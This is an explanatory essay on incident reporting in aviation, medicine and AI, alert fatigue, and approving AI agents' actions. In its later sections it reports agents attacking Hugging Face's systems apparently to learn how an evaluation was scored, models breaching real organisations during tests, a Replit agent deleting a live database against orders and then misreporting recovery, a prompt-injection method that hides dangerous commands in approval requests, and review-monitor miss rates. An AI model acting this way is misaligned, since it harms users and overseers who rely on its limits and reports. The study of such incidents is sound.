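On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

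The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a programme to collect such reports. It soon asked NASA to receive them, because people would report more freely if the agency that could punish them never learned their names. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 and has received over 2.3 million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others.

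According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. The analysts combine reports of the same event, remove anything that could identify the people involved, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name. They add the reports they select for detailed analysis to a public database and destroy the originals. Fujitsu did nearly the opposite with Horizon errors, which it recorded in a private log.

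If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can remove it, but it has no power to order a change. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might misread in bad weather. NASA has sent over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

The FAA also gives people a reason to report. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it may not use a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported the incident within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence.

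A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude may not know whether a controller noticed. The FAA can't use her report of the mistake against her, and the report will protect her licence if the controller did notice, so she has good reason to file it. The FAA acknowledges that some people report mainly to protect themselves, but their reports can still reveal problems such as a confusing chart. OpenAI protects its models' confessions from penalties in a similar way.

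### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents separately from the FAA. It determines their probable causes and recommends changes, but it doesn't punish anyone, and American law forbids using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its independence matters because the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes.

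An Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on board. The controller was handling 12 aircraft shortly before the collision, and the helicopter crew had told him they could see the airliner. In her evidence to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), explained why people had expected the arrangement to work and why two automatic warning systems had not prevented the collision, rather than simply blaming the controller or the crew.

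An alert in the control tower warned of the conflict, and the controller responded about six seconds later. But the same kind of alert had sounded during 18 of his transmissions in the previous half-hour, and an earlier study had estimated that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance. The airliner's own system alerted its pilots to nearby traffic but gave no instructions for avoiding it. Its designers had blocked such instructions below 900 feet during descent, partly to limit false alarms.

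The NTSB concluded that the airliner's collision-avoidance system had worked as designed and was still ineffective. An investigator looking only for malfunctions would have missed this problem, and the one in Robodebt too. In simulations with a newer system, letting it give pilots instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether the altitude limit for these instructions could safely be lowered, and to make control tower alerts show how serious each conflict is.

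Recipients can easily ignore recommendations like these. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if urgent, and to report progress at least once a year. The NTSB keeps each recommendation "open" until it is satisfied with the response. The FAA explains that a recipient doesn't have to do what the NTSB proposes, but has to state formally what it will or won't do and why. This puts some pressure on an agency that would rather do nothing, but often not enough. In July 2026, six months after the NTSB had made 50 recommendations about the collision, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was no closer to addressing many of the safety gaps behind it.

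The collision also shows that collecting reports isn't enough. From February 2020 to October 2024, pilots described 85 close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport in one reporting programme, or about 1.5 a month. In radar-based data from 2018 to 2025, helicopters on the two routes in question came within 500 feet of an airliner an average of 5.6 times a month. By a looser measure, helicopters and aeroplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month. The periods and definitions differ, but pilots evidently reported only a small part of the close encounters.

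The FAA had access to these sources and still missed the risk. Before the accident, it had not used some of the radar data to track close encounters. It also had a program that automatically flagged risky events, but the staff who reviewed them mostly checked for rule violations, so they could miss flights that were legal but dangerous. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local air traffic control staff who had raised concerns about the area.

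### What depends on aviation

Thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft under the same rules, so a lesson from one cockpit usually applies in many others. A shared design also spreads its faults, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, but the FAA can order every American operator of an aircraft type to make a repair. By contrast, companies use one language model to write adverts, screen job applicants and summarise medical notes. The model can fail differently in each job, and no single regulator covers them all.

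Pilots are also unusually good witnesses. A pilot who nearly hits a helicopter often notices, and her own life is at stake, but a caseworker who approves a wrong benefits decision may never find out. Aircraft recorders preserve what the crew said and what the machine did, whereas an office may not keep the input that led a chatbot to a wrong answer, and the chatbot's supplier may have replaced the model before anyone investigates. The waiver also works because pilots have licences to lose. Most people who use AI at work have no such licence, and the companies that develop it worry more about lawsuits and lost customers.

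A neutral recipient, protection for the person reporting and a duty to answer recommendations can all work outside aviation, and NASA already runs a similar reporting system for railways. AI should be easier to correct in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, while airlines have to modify their aircraft one at a time.

### Does it cost more to admit a mistake?

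Doctors and hospital managers have long worried that admitting an error invites a lawsuit. The University of Michigan's health system tested this from 2001 by investigating injuries to patients, telling them what it found, and offering compensation where it was at fault. If it found no error, it explained why and defended itself, in court if necessary.

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error*, compared the periods before the programme began and after it was fully running. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters (hospital discharges and outpatient visits), and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to settle a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years. Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the health system's revenue.

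A comparison like this can't show that the programme caused the improvement, as Kachalia and colleagues say. Malpractice claims fell across Michigan in the later years of the study. The hospital also linked its investigations to efforts to improve care, so it may have injured fewer patients. But the claims rate was flat before the programme and began to fall after it started, so an older trend is less likely to explain the result.

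The choice of denominator also makes the programme look more effective. The number of claims fell by 24%, from about 106 a year before July 2001 to about 80 a year afterwards, while the rate per patient encounter fell by 41%. Most of the difference must come from growth in the number of encounters. If the additional encounters were mainly routine outpatient visits, which seldom lead to claims, the rate would have fallen even without any change in how the hospital treated injured patients.

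A later study by Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (2018), compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that had similar programmes with trends at hospitals that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and none got worse. But LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz argue in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (2023) that the analysis contains three serious statistical flaws, so this study isn't conclusive either.

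Whether disclosure saves money depends heavily on how many injured patients would otherwise not have complained. Suppose a hospital's errors injure 100 people, of whom 10 would sue at an average cost of $400,000 (close to the cost of a lawsuit in Michigan before the programme). Saying nothing costs the hospital $4 million. If it tells all 100 and settles with each for $75,000, it pays $7.5 million. Disclosure saves money only if the hospital pays 53 or fewer of them.

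The $75,000 in this example is the median payment that *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found. Of 989 events that went through the hospitals' programme, 91% did not qualify for compensation and only 5% led to claims or lawsuits. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead* compares the $75,000 with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits. The comparison is unfair because people with worse injuries are more likely to sue.

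These studies suggest that honest disclosure is unlikely to ruin a hospital financially and may save it money. They provide less evidence about whether it makes patients safer. Even if a hospital paid more because injured people learned the truth, telling them would not have been a mistake.

### Cruise and the cost of hiding a failure

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise's staff met regulators the next day, they tried to play a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that staff had known about the dragging and had relied on the video to show it, but poor internet connections may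 have prevented some regulators from seeing that part.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it judged the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise's chief executive resigned the next month. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report, and $112,500 to a state regulator. General Motors, which had spent over $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

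The fines were small compared with the loss of the permits. Nobody can say how much of that loss Cruise would have avoided by giving a full account on the first day, since the regulator had two reasons to suspend it. But another driver had caused the original collision, so the truth would have made Cruise look fairly sympathetic.

Cases like this one make hiding a failure look more costly than it usually is, because the public never hears about the failures that stay hidden. Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a company $10 million and being caught hiding it would cost $100 million. A company that cares only about money will stay silent if it thinks the chance of being caught is below 10%. Regulators can encourage disclosure by making it cheaper, as the FAA did, or by raising the chance of being caught through inspections, mandatory record-keeping and protection for whistleblowers.

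### What AI companies must report

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report some AI incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which are classed as having systemic risk. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, which take exceptional computing power to train.

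| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
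| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | No duty to publish | In practice, when the high-risk rules apply (December 2027 or August 2028) |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | Reports exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
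| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office | January 2027 |

An incident is "serious" under the AI Act if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring program that illegally rejected thousands of women could therefore qualify.

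It would not qualify as a critical safety incident in California. That category covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

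Except in that last category, the duties begin only after harm has occurred. Rules like these would not have required a report from the crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974. None of the laws offers a waiver like the pilots', so a developer that reports an incident may be giving the authorities evidence against itself. The lack of a waiver is reasonable for serious harm, where the public needs more than voluntary reports, but it encourages companies to interpret the reporting requirements narrowly. Aviation requires notification of accidents and protects voluntary reports of everything else, while AI law so far has mainly compulsory reporting.

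### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database, which is run by a nonprofit. It takes voluntary submissions from the public and draws mostly on news stories. A council that wants to buy fraud-detection software can look up how similar programs went wrong elsewhere and test for the same faults, and one well-documented case is enough for this.

The number of cases is much less informative. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. If people used AI twice as much in 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%. If journalists also became more likely to report AI failures, the true fall was larger.

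Comparing products by their incident counts can rank them wrongly, because some are used more than others. Suppose a popular chatbot has 40 recorded incidents in 100 million uses and a less popular one has 8 in 4 million. The popular chatbot has more incidents, but the other has five times as many per use (2 per million against 0.4).

Aviation's reports have the same weakness. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. This 39% drop doesn't show that flying became safer. The FAA warns that people generally shouldn't use the reports to measure trends, because nobody knows what share of incidents they capture, but it considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

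Estimating a failure rate requires the number of uses and a sample of cases checked regardless of whether anyone complained. News stories can't establish the rate, however many there are. AI companies usually know the number of uses but rarely publish it. An agency that uses AI to process claims could produce both the count and the sample by auditing 500 randomly chosen decisions a year. If the auditors found 10 errors, the error rate would probably be between 1% and 4%.

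### Three tests of disclosure in 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of the agents' cyber skills. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August, 37 days after that discovery. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Readers could therefore compare the company's account with an outside one. Unlike the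 NTSB, however, METR has no legal power to demand records, so it can investigate a company only as far as the company lets it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest evaluations at least three months after they took place. The three organisations could examine their own systems, but Anthropic held the records of what its models had done and why. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. This may mean that the company kept looking, which is to its credit, but it also means that the July account was incomplete.

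OpenAI also learned in August of a breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported the breach to Australia on 10 September, a delay of between ten days and nearly six weeks. The government could check its own logs once it knew, but until then it had no reason to look for this breach.

The new reporting laws might not have led to faster warnings. Without deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, these breaches would probably fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident, unless the category for deceiving a developer applied. The EU's voluntary code is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. If it covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July. The EU doesn't have to publish such reports, so the public may not find out whether a company filed one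 on time.

None of the four duties requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model. Hugging Face noticed the attack by itself, but a smaller organisation might not have. A rule could require developers to notify victims within a few days of discovering a breach. Once the victim had secured its systems, the developer would also have to publish the dates of the incident, the discovery and the notification. An independent investigator with access to the developer's records could then check those dates.

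## Can technology work unnoticed and still be trusted appropriately?

Much of the technology people rely on goes unnoticed while it works. A driver doesn't watch her automatic brakes, and few people think about their thermostat. This saves effort, but it also deprives people of experience that could teach them how far to trust a machine.

### Calm technology

In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), the computer scientist Mark Weiser of Xerox PARC argued that the most profound technologies disappear into everyday life. People read a street sign without noticing that they are reading. A typical car already contained 22 electric motors, and Weiser thought a driver might notice each one start but would gain nothing by it. He expected people to use hundreds of computers in every room without thinking about them, which he called ubiquitous computing.

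Weiser and his colleague John Seely Brown set out a way to design for such a world, first in 1995 and then in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996). Calm technology stays at the edge of attention, moves to the centre when needed, and then moves back. A driver normally ignores the sound of her engine but notices an unusual noise, so she must have been following the sound all along. Weiser and Brown argue that people can keep track of far more things this way than if each one needed their full attention, and that being able to bring one of them to the centre gives people control.

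Their best-known example is the Dangling String, an eight-foot piece of plastic that the artist Natalie Jeremijenko hung from a small motor in an office ceiling. Each piece of data passing through the computer network made the motor twitch. The string barely moved when the network was quiet and whirled noisily when it was busy, so people in nearby offices could tell how heavy the traffic was without looking at a screen.

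Drivers get almost no information from the car's hidden electric motors, but they can learn what the engine normally sounds like and recognise a change. When people can't notice a machine working at all, they can only decide whether to trust it from its reputation or the absence of obvious trouble, which is weak evidence if failures are rare.

People also can't object to a use of technology that they don't know about. Weiser's laboratory used badges that tracked staff around the building to route phone calls to them, and he warned that managers, officials and marketing firms could abuse the same information. A single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room.

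### What a breakdown reveals

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied software that linked about 1,400 biologists who worked on the same species of tiny worm. They observe that people normally overlook working infrastructure but notice it when it breaks, for example when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. What counts as infrastructure also depends on the person, since a cook takes the water supply for granted while a plumber works on it.

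A breakdown does damage, and people may not learn much from it. *Now You See It* (2021) questions whether failures are good opportunities to understand infrastructure. It contrasts the view that a technology works because of its design with the view that it keeps working because people constantly maintain and repair it. If the second view is right, an organisation that wants to know how well a system works should ask its maintenance staff before anything breaks.

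Many software failures don't interrupt anything. Everyone in a building notices a power cut, but a program that miscalculates one benefit claim in 50 keeps producing letters, and the wrong ones look just like the correct ones. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years this way. Its victims noticed the results, but each saw only their own case.

### Showing the seams

Designers can instead let users see some of a system's limits while it is working. Weiser called for systems with "beautiful seams", and Chalmers and MacColl developed the idea in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*. Their everyday example is the mobile phone. Its bars show signal strength, so a caller can move to a better spot. The phone also switches between transmitters as she travels, but most users have no reason to know when this happens.

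Chalmers and MacColl learned the value of seams from a system they built for an exhibition in Glasgow. One visitor walked around with a handheld computer while two others explored the exhibition online, and all three saw each other's positions on a map. Half of the position estimates for the visitor in the room were accurate to within about half a metre, and 95% to within 1.83 metres. But the map showed her as a precise point, which sometimes jumped by up to two metres, and the others couldn't always tell which exhibit she was looking at. Chalmers and MacColl concluded that it might have been better to show the area she was probably in.

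A designer can handle uncertain information in four ways. She can show only what is known to be correct, show everything as if it were correct, show the uncertainty, or make use of the uncertainty. Phone maps now commonly show uncertainty as a circle around the user's position that grows when the estimate gets worse. Users can read the circle with almost no attention, and it keeps them from blaming themselves when the map puts them on the wrong side of a river.

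Chalmers and MacColl don't claim that seams are always good. A sensible test for showing a limit is whether the user could act differently if she knew about it. By this test, a phone should show signal bars but usually not changes of transmitter.

### Brakes that act without asking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Most drivers rarely feel it brake. ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers that signed a voluntary US pledge in 2016 now fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles there.

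The largest study of the effects of automatic emergency braking (AEB) is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. For cars with and without AEB, it compared the number of crashes that AEB is meant to prevent with the number that it shouldn't affect. If cars without AEB had 100 crashes of the first kind for every 100 of the second, and cars with AEB had 51, the estimated reduction would be 49%.

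They did find this for crashes in which a car ran into the vehicle ahead, with a 55% reduction in those involving moderate or worse injuries. AEB has also improved, with the overall reduction rising from 44% for older systems to 53% for newer ones. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a University of Michigan study with General Motors, in which AEB on the company's recent models reduced injury crashes by 57%.

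The PARTS data showed whether a car was built with AEB, but not whether AEB was on when the car crashed. If some drivers had switched it off, the study understates how well AEB works when it is on.

Drivers have less reason to rely on AEB in other situations. Versions designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 8.5%. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) describes tests of four new cars by AAA, an American motoring organisation. All four avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but three failed to prevent a crash when another vehicle turned into their path. One, the Hyundai Tucson, did not respond during left turns made without a turn signal. This limitation is worth telling drivers about, because a driver who knew about it could remember to signal.

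AEB also brakes when it shouldn't. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled over 421,000 vehicles because their camera software could apply the brakes too early. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the company had received 376 reports about the system in 18 months, including reports of four crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 475 reports of unwanted braking in an investigation of about 295,000 Hondas, with three crashes and eight injuries.

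PARTS's main figure doesn't capture crashes like those in the Hyundai recall, because it counts cars that ran into others, and a car that brakes for no reason is usually the one that gets hit. But the omission is probably small. If one car in 200 would run into the vehicle ahead each year without AEB, then AEB that prevented 49% of these crashes would prevent about 1,000 a year among 421,000 cars. Even if false braking caused 50 times as many crashes as the four Hyundai reported, the benefit would still be much larger.

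The balance may be different for heavy lorries, which take longer to stop and carry loads that can shift. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that an American investigation into false braking on two makes of lorry had collected 24 reports of crashes and one of a death. The Paccar recall involved radar software that failed to save a setting, so it treated the radar as if it were mounted further to the left and could mistake objects in the next lane for obstacles.

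### Software the pilots didn't know about

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in certain manoeuvres, and MCAS countered this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it should rarely have activated on a normal flight. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

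The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The following March, a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157.

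Boeing reasoned that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because they would recognise its effect as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 US House committee report, the company assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

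A warning that the two sensors disagreed would have helped the crew find the cause. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have this warning, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but didn't tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

AEB and MCAS both act rarely and without the operator's approval, but a person can check AEB far more easily. When a car brakes by itself, the driver can usually see whether anything is in front of it, and the brakes normally release within seconds. The Lion Air pilots could feel the nose drop and see a wheel turning beside them, but they couldn't tell which sensor was wrong or that software was responding to it. MCAS also kept repeating a mistaken action until someone cut the power to the motor.

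Pilots needed to be told about MCAS, but telling them did not prevent a second crash. The Ethiopian crew had the instructions Boeing issued after the first crash, and they cut power to the motor that MCAS controlled. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the manual wheel meant to replace the motor. When the 737 MAX returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors, acted only once each time the nose rose too high, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.

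### Why people ignore alerts

As in medical screening, a machine that alerts people whenever something could be wrong will raise mostly false alarms if the problem is rare, even if its detector is excellent. Suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a detector catches 99% of the events but also raises an alarm in 1% of the other cases. In 100,000 cases, it will detect 99 of the 100 events and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alerts will be right. The table compares three ways of improving this percentage.

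| Detector | Events caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of events, 1% false alarms | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches every event, 1% false alarms | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches 99% of events, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two of the original detectors, which must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |

Catching the last event barely changes how far people can trust an alert. If two detectors make their mistakes independently, requiring them to agree makes alerts much more trustworthy and misses only one more event. A second sensor could have done the same for MCAS. AEB instead reduces false alarms by braking only when a collision looks imminent, when real emergencies are much more common than in driving as a whole.

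In hospitals, most alarms are false or unimportant. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in all. Staff heard 187 alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of irregular heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

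Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The nurses may have been busier at those times, so the study doesn't prove that the alarms slowed them down. But slowing down would be reasonable, because if 99 alarms in 100 require no action, a nurse who leaves one patient to answer another's alarm will usually have made the wrong choice.

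Telling staff to pay more attention is therefore unlikely to help much, but removing alarms can. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes how a Boston hospital switched off heart-monitor alarms that needed no response and made the rest more prominent. The number of audible alarms on the unit fell from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the staff reported no harm from missed events. A before-and-after study of one unit can't rule out rare harm, but the nurses could not have given much thought to each of 88,000 alarms a week.

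### When is an interruption worth it?

A machine should interrupt someone when

p × h > c,

where p is the chance that she will change the outcome, h is the harm she would avoid by doing so, and c is the cost of her attention. The value of p depends on more than the accuracy of the alert, because she also has to understand it and be able to act in time.

Suppose 9% of the alerts from a pharmacist's software are right, and she corrects half of the errors they identify. Then 4.5% of alerts lead to a correction. If a typical error would cause £200 of harm, each alert is worth £9 on average. The two minutes she spends checking it might cost £1.50, so the interruption is worthwhile. If a typical error would cause only £20 of harm, each alert is worth 90 pence and the software should not interrupt her.

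An alert can also make people less likely to act on other alerts. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a study of doctors and nurses in primary care, found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same appointment. Suppose the pharmacist gets 20 of the £9 alerts a day, which are together worth £150 after subtracting the cost of her time. She also gets ten important alerts a day, each of which prevents £500 of harm if she acts on it. If the £9 alerts make her act on 75% of the important ones instead of 80%, they cause £250 of harm a day, so she would be better off without them.

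Designers who judge each alert separately will miss the alerts' combined effect. Every department that adds a warning will think its own is justified, so someone has to be responsible for the total number.

The rule also explains why AEB brakes without the driver's approval. A driver with a second left before a collision can't read and answer a question, so p is close to zero and the car has to brake or do nothing. When there is more time, information that isn't worth an interruption may still be worth displaying at the edge of the user's attention, because this makes c much smaller. A pharmacist might see minor warnings as a small coloured mark beside each prescription, which she can open if something else about the prescription seems odd.

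### Approving an agent's actions

The same problem has returned with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending emails. Many agents pause and ask the user to approve certain actions. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each answer takes 20 seconds, the user spends more than an hour a day answering, and she can't leave the agent to work alone.

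Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of these requests. If nearly all the requests are harmless, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve without thinking. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user rejects 70. She may have stopped all five, but if she rejects requests at random, there is a 70% chance that she stopped none. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require testing users on requests already known to be harmful or harmless, like the planted cases used to test human reviewers.

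Experienced users often give up approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but users who don't approve each step have more occasions to interrupt, so the higher rate doesn't show that they supervise the agent more closely overall. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions either group missed.

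A request for approval can also mislead the user. *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* (2025), by the security company Checkmarx, showed that an attacker could plant text that makes an agent bury a dangerous command in a long, innocent-looking request. A user with automation bias is particularly likely to approve it. Software outside the language model should therefore write the request and put the exact action and what it will affect at the top.

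Anthropic has tried two ways to reduce how often agents ask users for permission. One is a sandbox, which limits the files and websites an agent can reach and lets it act freely within those limits. The company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut requests for permission by 84% in Anthropic's own use. The other, auto mode, uses a language model to review actions in place of the user. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

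Anthropic is describing its own product in all of these studies, so independent tests would be more convincing. Still, the sandbox can limit harm even when a request is misjudged, because an agent that can't reach a company's payment system can't misuse it, whether or not its user is watching.

### What can replace constant attention?

Limiting what a system can do is usually the most dependable protection, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS. An agent that sorts invoices needs permission to read them and write to one spreadsheet, but not to pay them. With those limits, its owner can safely ignore most of what it does. Narrow limits also make trust easier to calibrate, because the owner only has to judge how well the agent does one job.

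Within those limits, an action needs less attention if someone can undo it. In the interruption rule, an undo button reduces h. In July 2025 a programming agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then reported that he couldn't recover the data, but he did, because it had not destroyed a working copy. A designer can make other actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding an outgoing email for ten minutes or a large payment until the next morning.

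If the agent had asked Lemkin only about actions he couldn't undo, he might have had five requests a day instead of 200. He could have spent two minutes on each and still saved most of an hour.

Being able to undo an agent's actions helps only if someone finds the error in time, and for that they need a readable log. A complete record of an agent's 3,000 steps is useful to an investigator but too long for anyone to read every evening. The user needs a short list of what changed outside the agent's own workspace, such as files it deleted, messages it sent and money it spent, with a way to look up the details. Ordinary software should compile this list from the actions themselves, because the agent's own summary may be wrong, as Lemkin's case shows. The user can then check a few entries at random, and should do so while the actions can still be undone.

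An off switch has to be visible, and people need to know what will happen when they use it. The 737 MAX had switches that stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the electric motor that the pilots needed to level the aircraft. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's records could leave some in the old system and some in the new one. The agent's designers should include safe stopping points, and the user should practise stopping it before an emergency.

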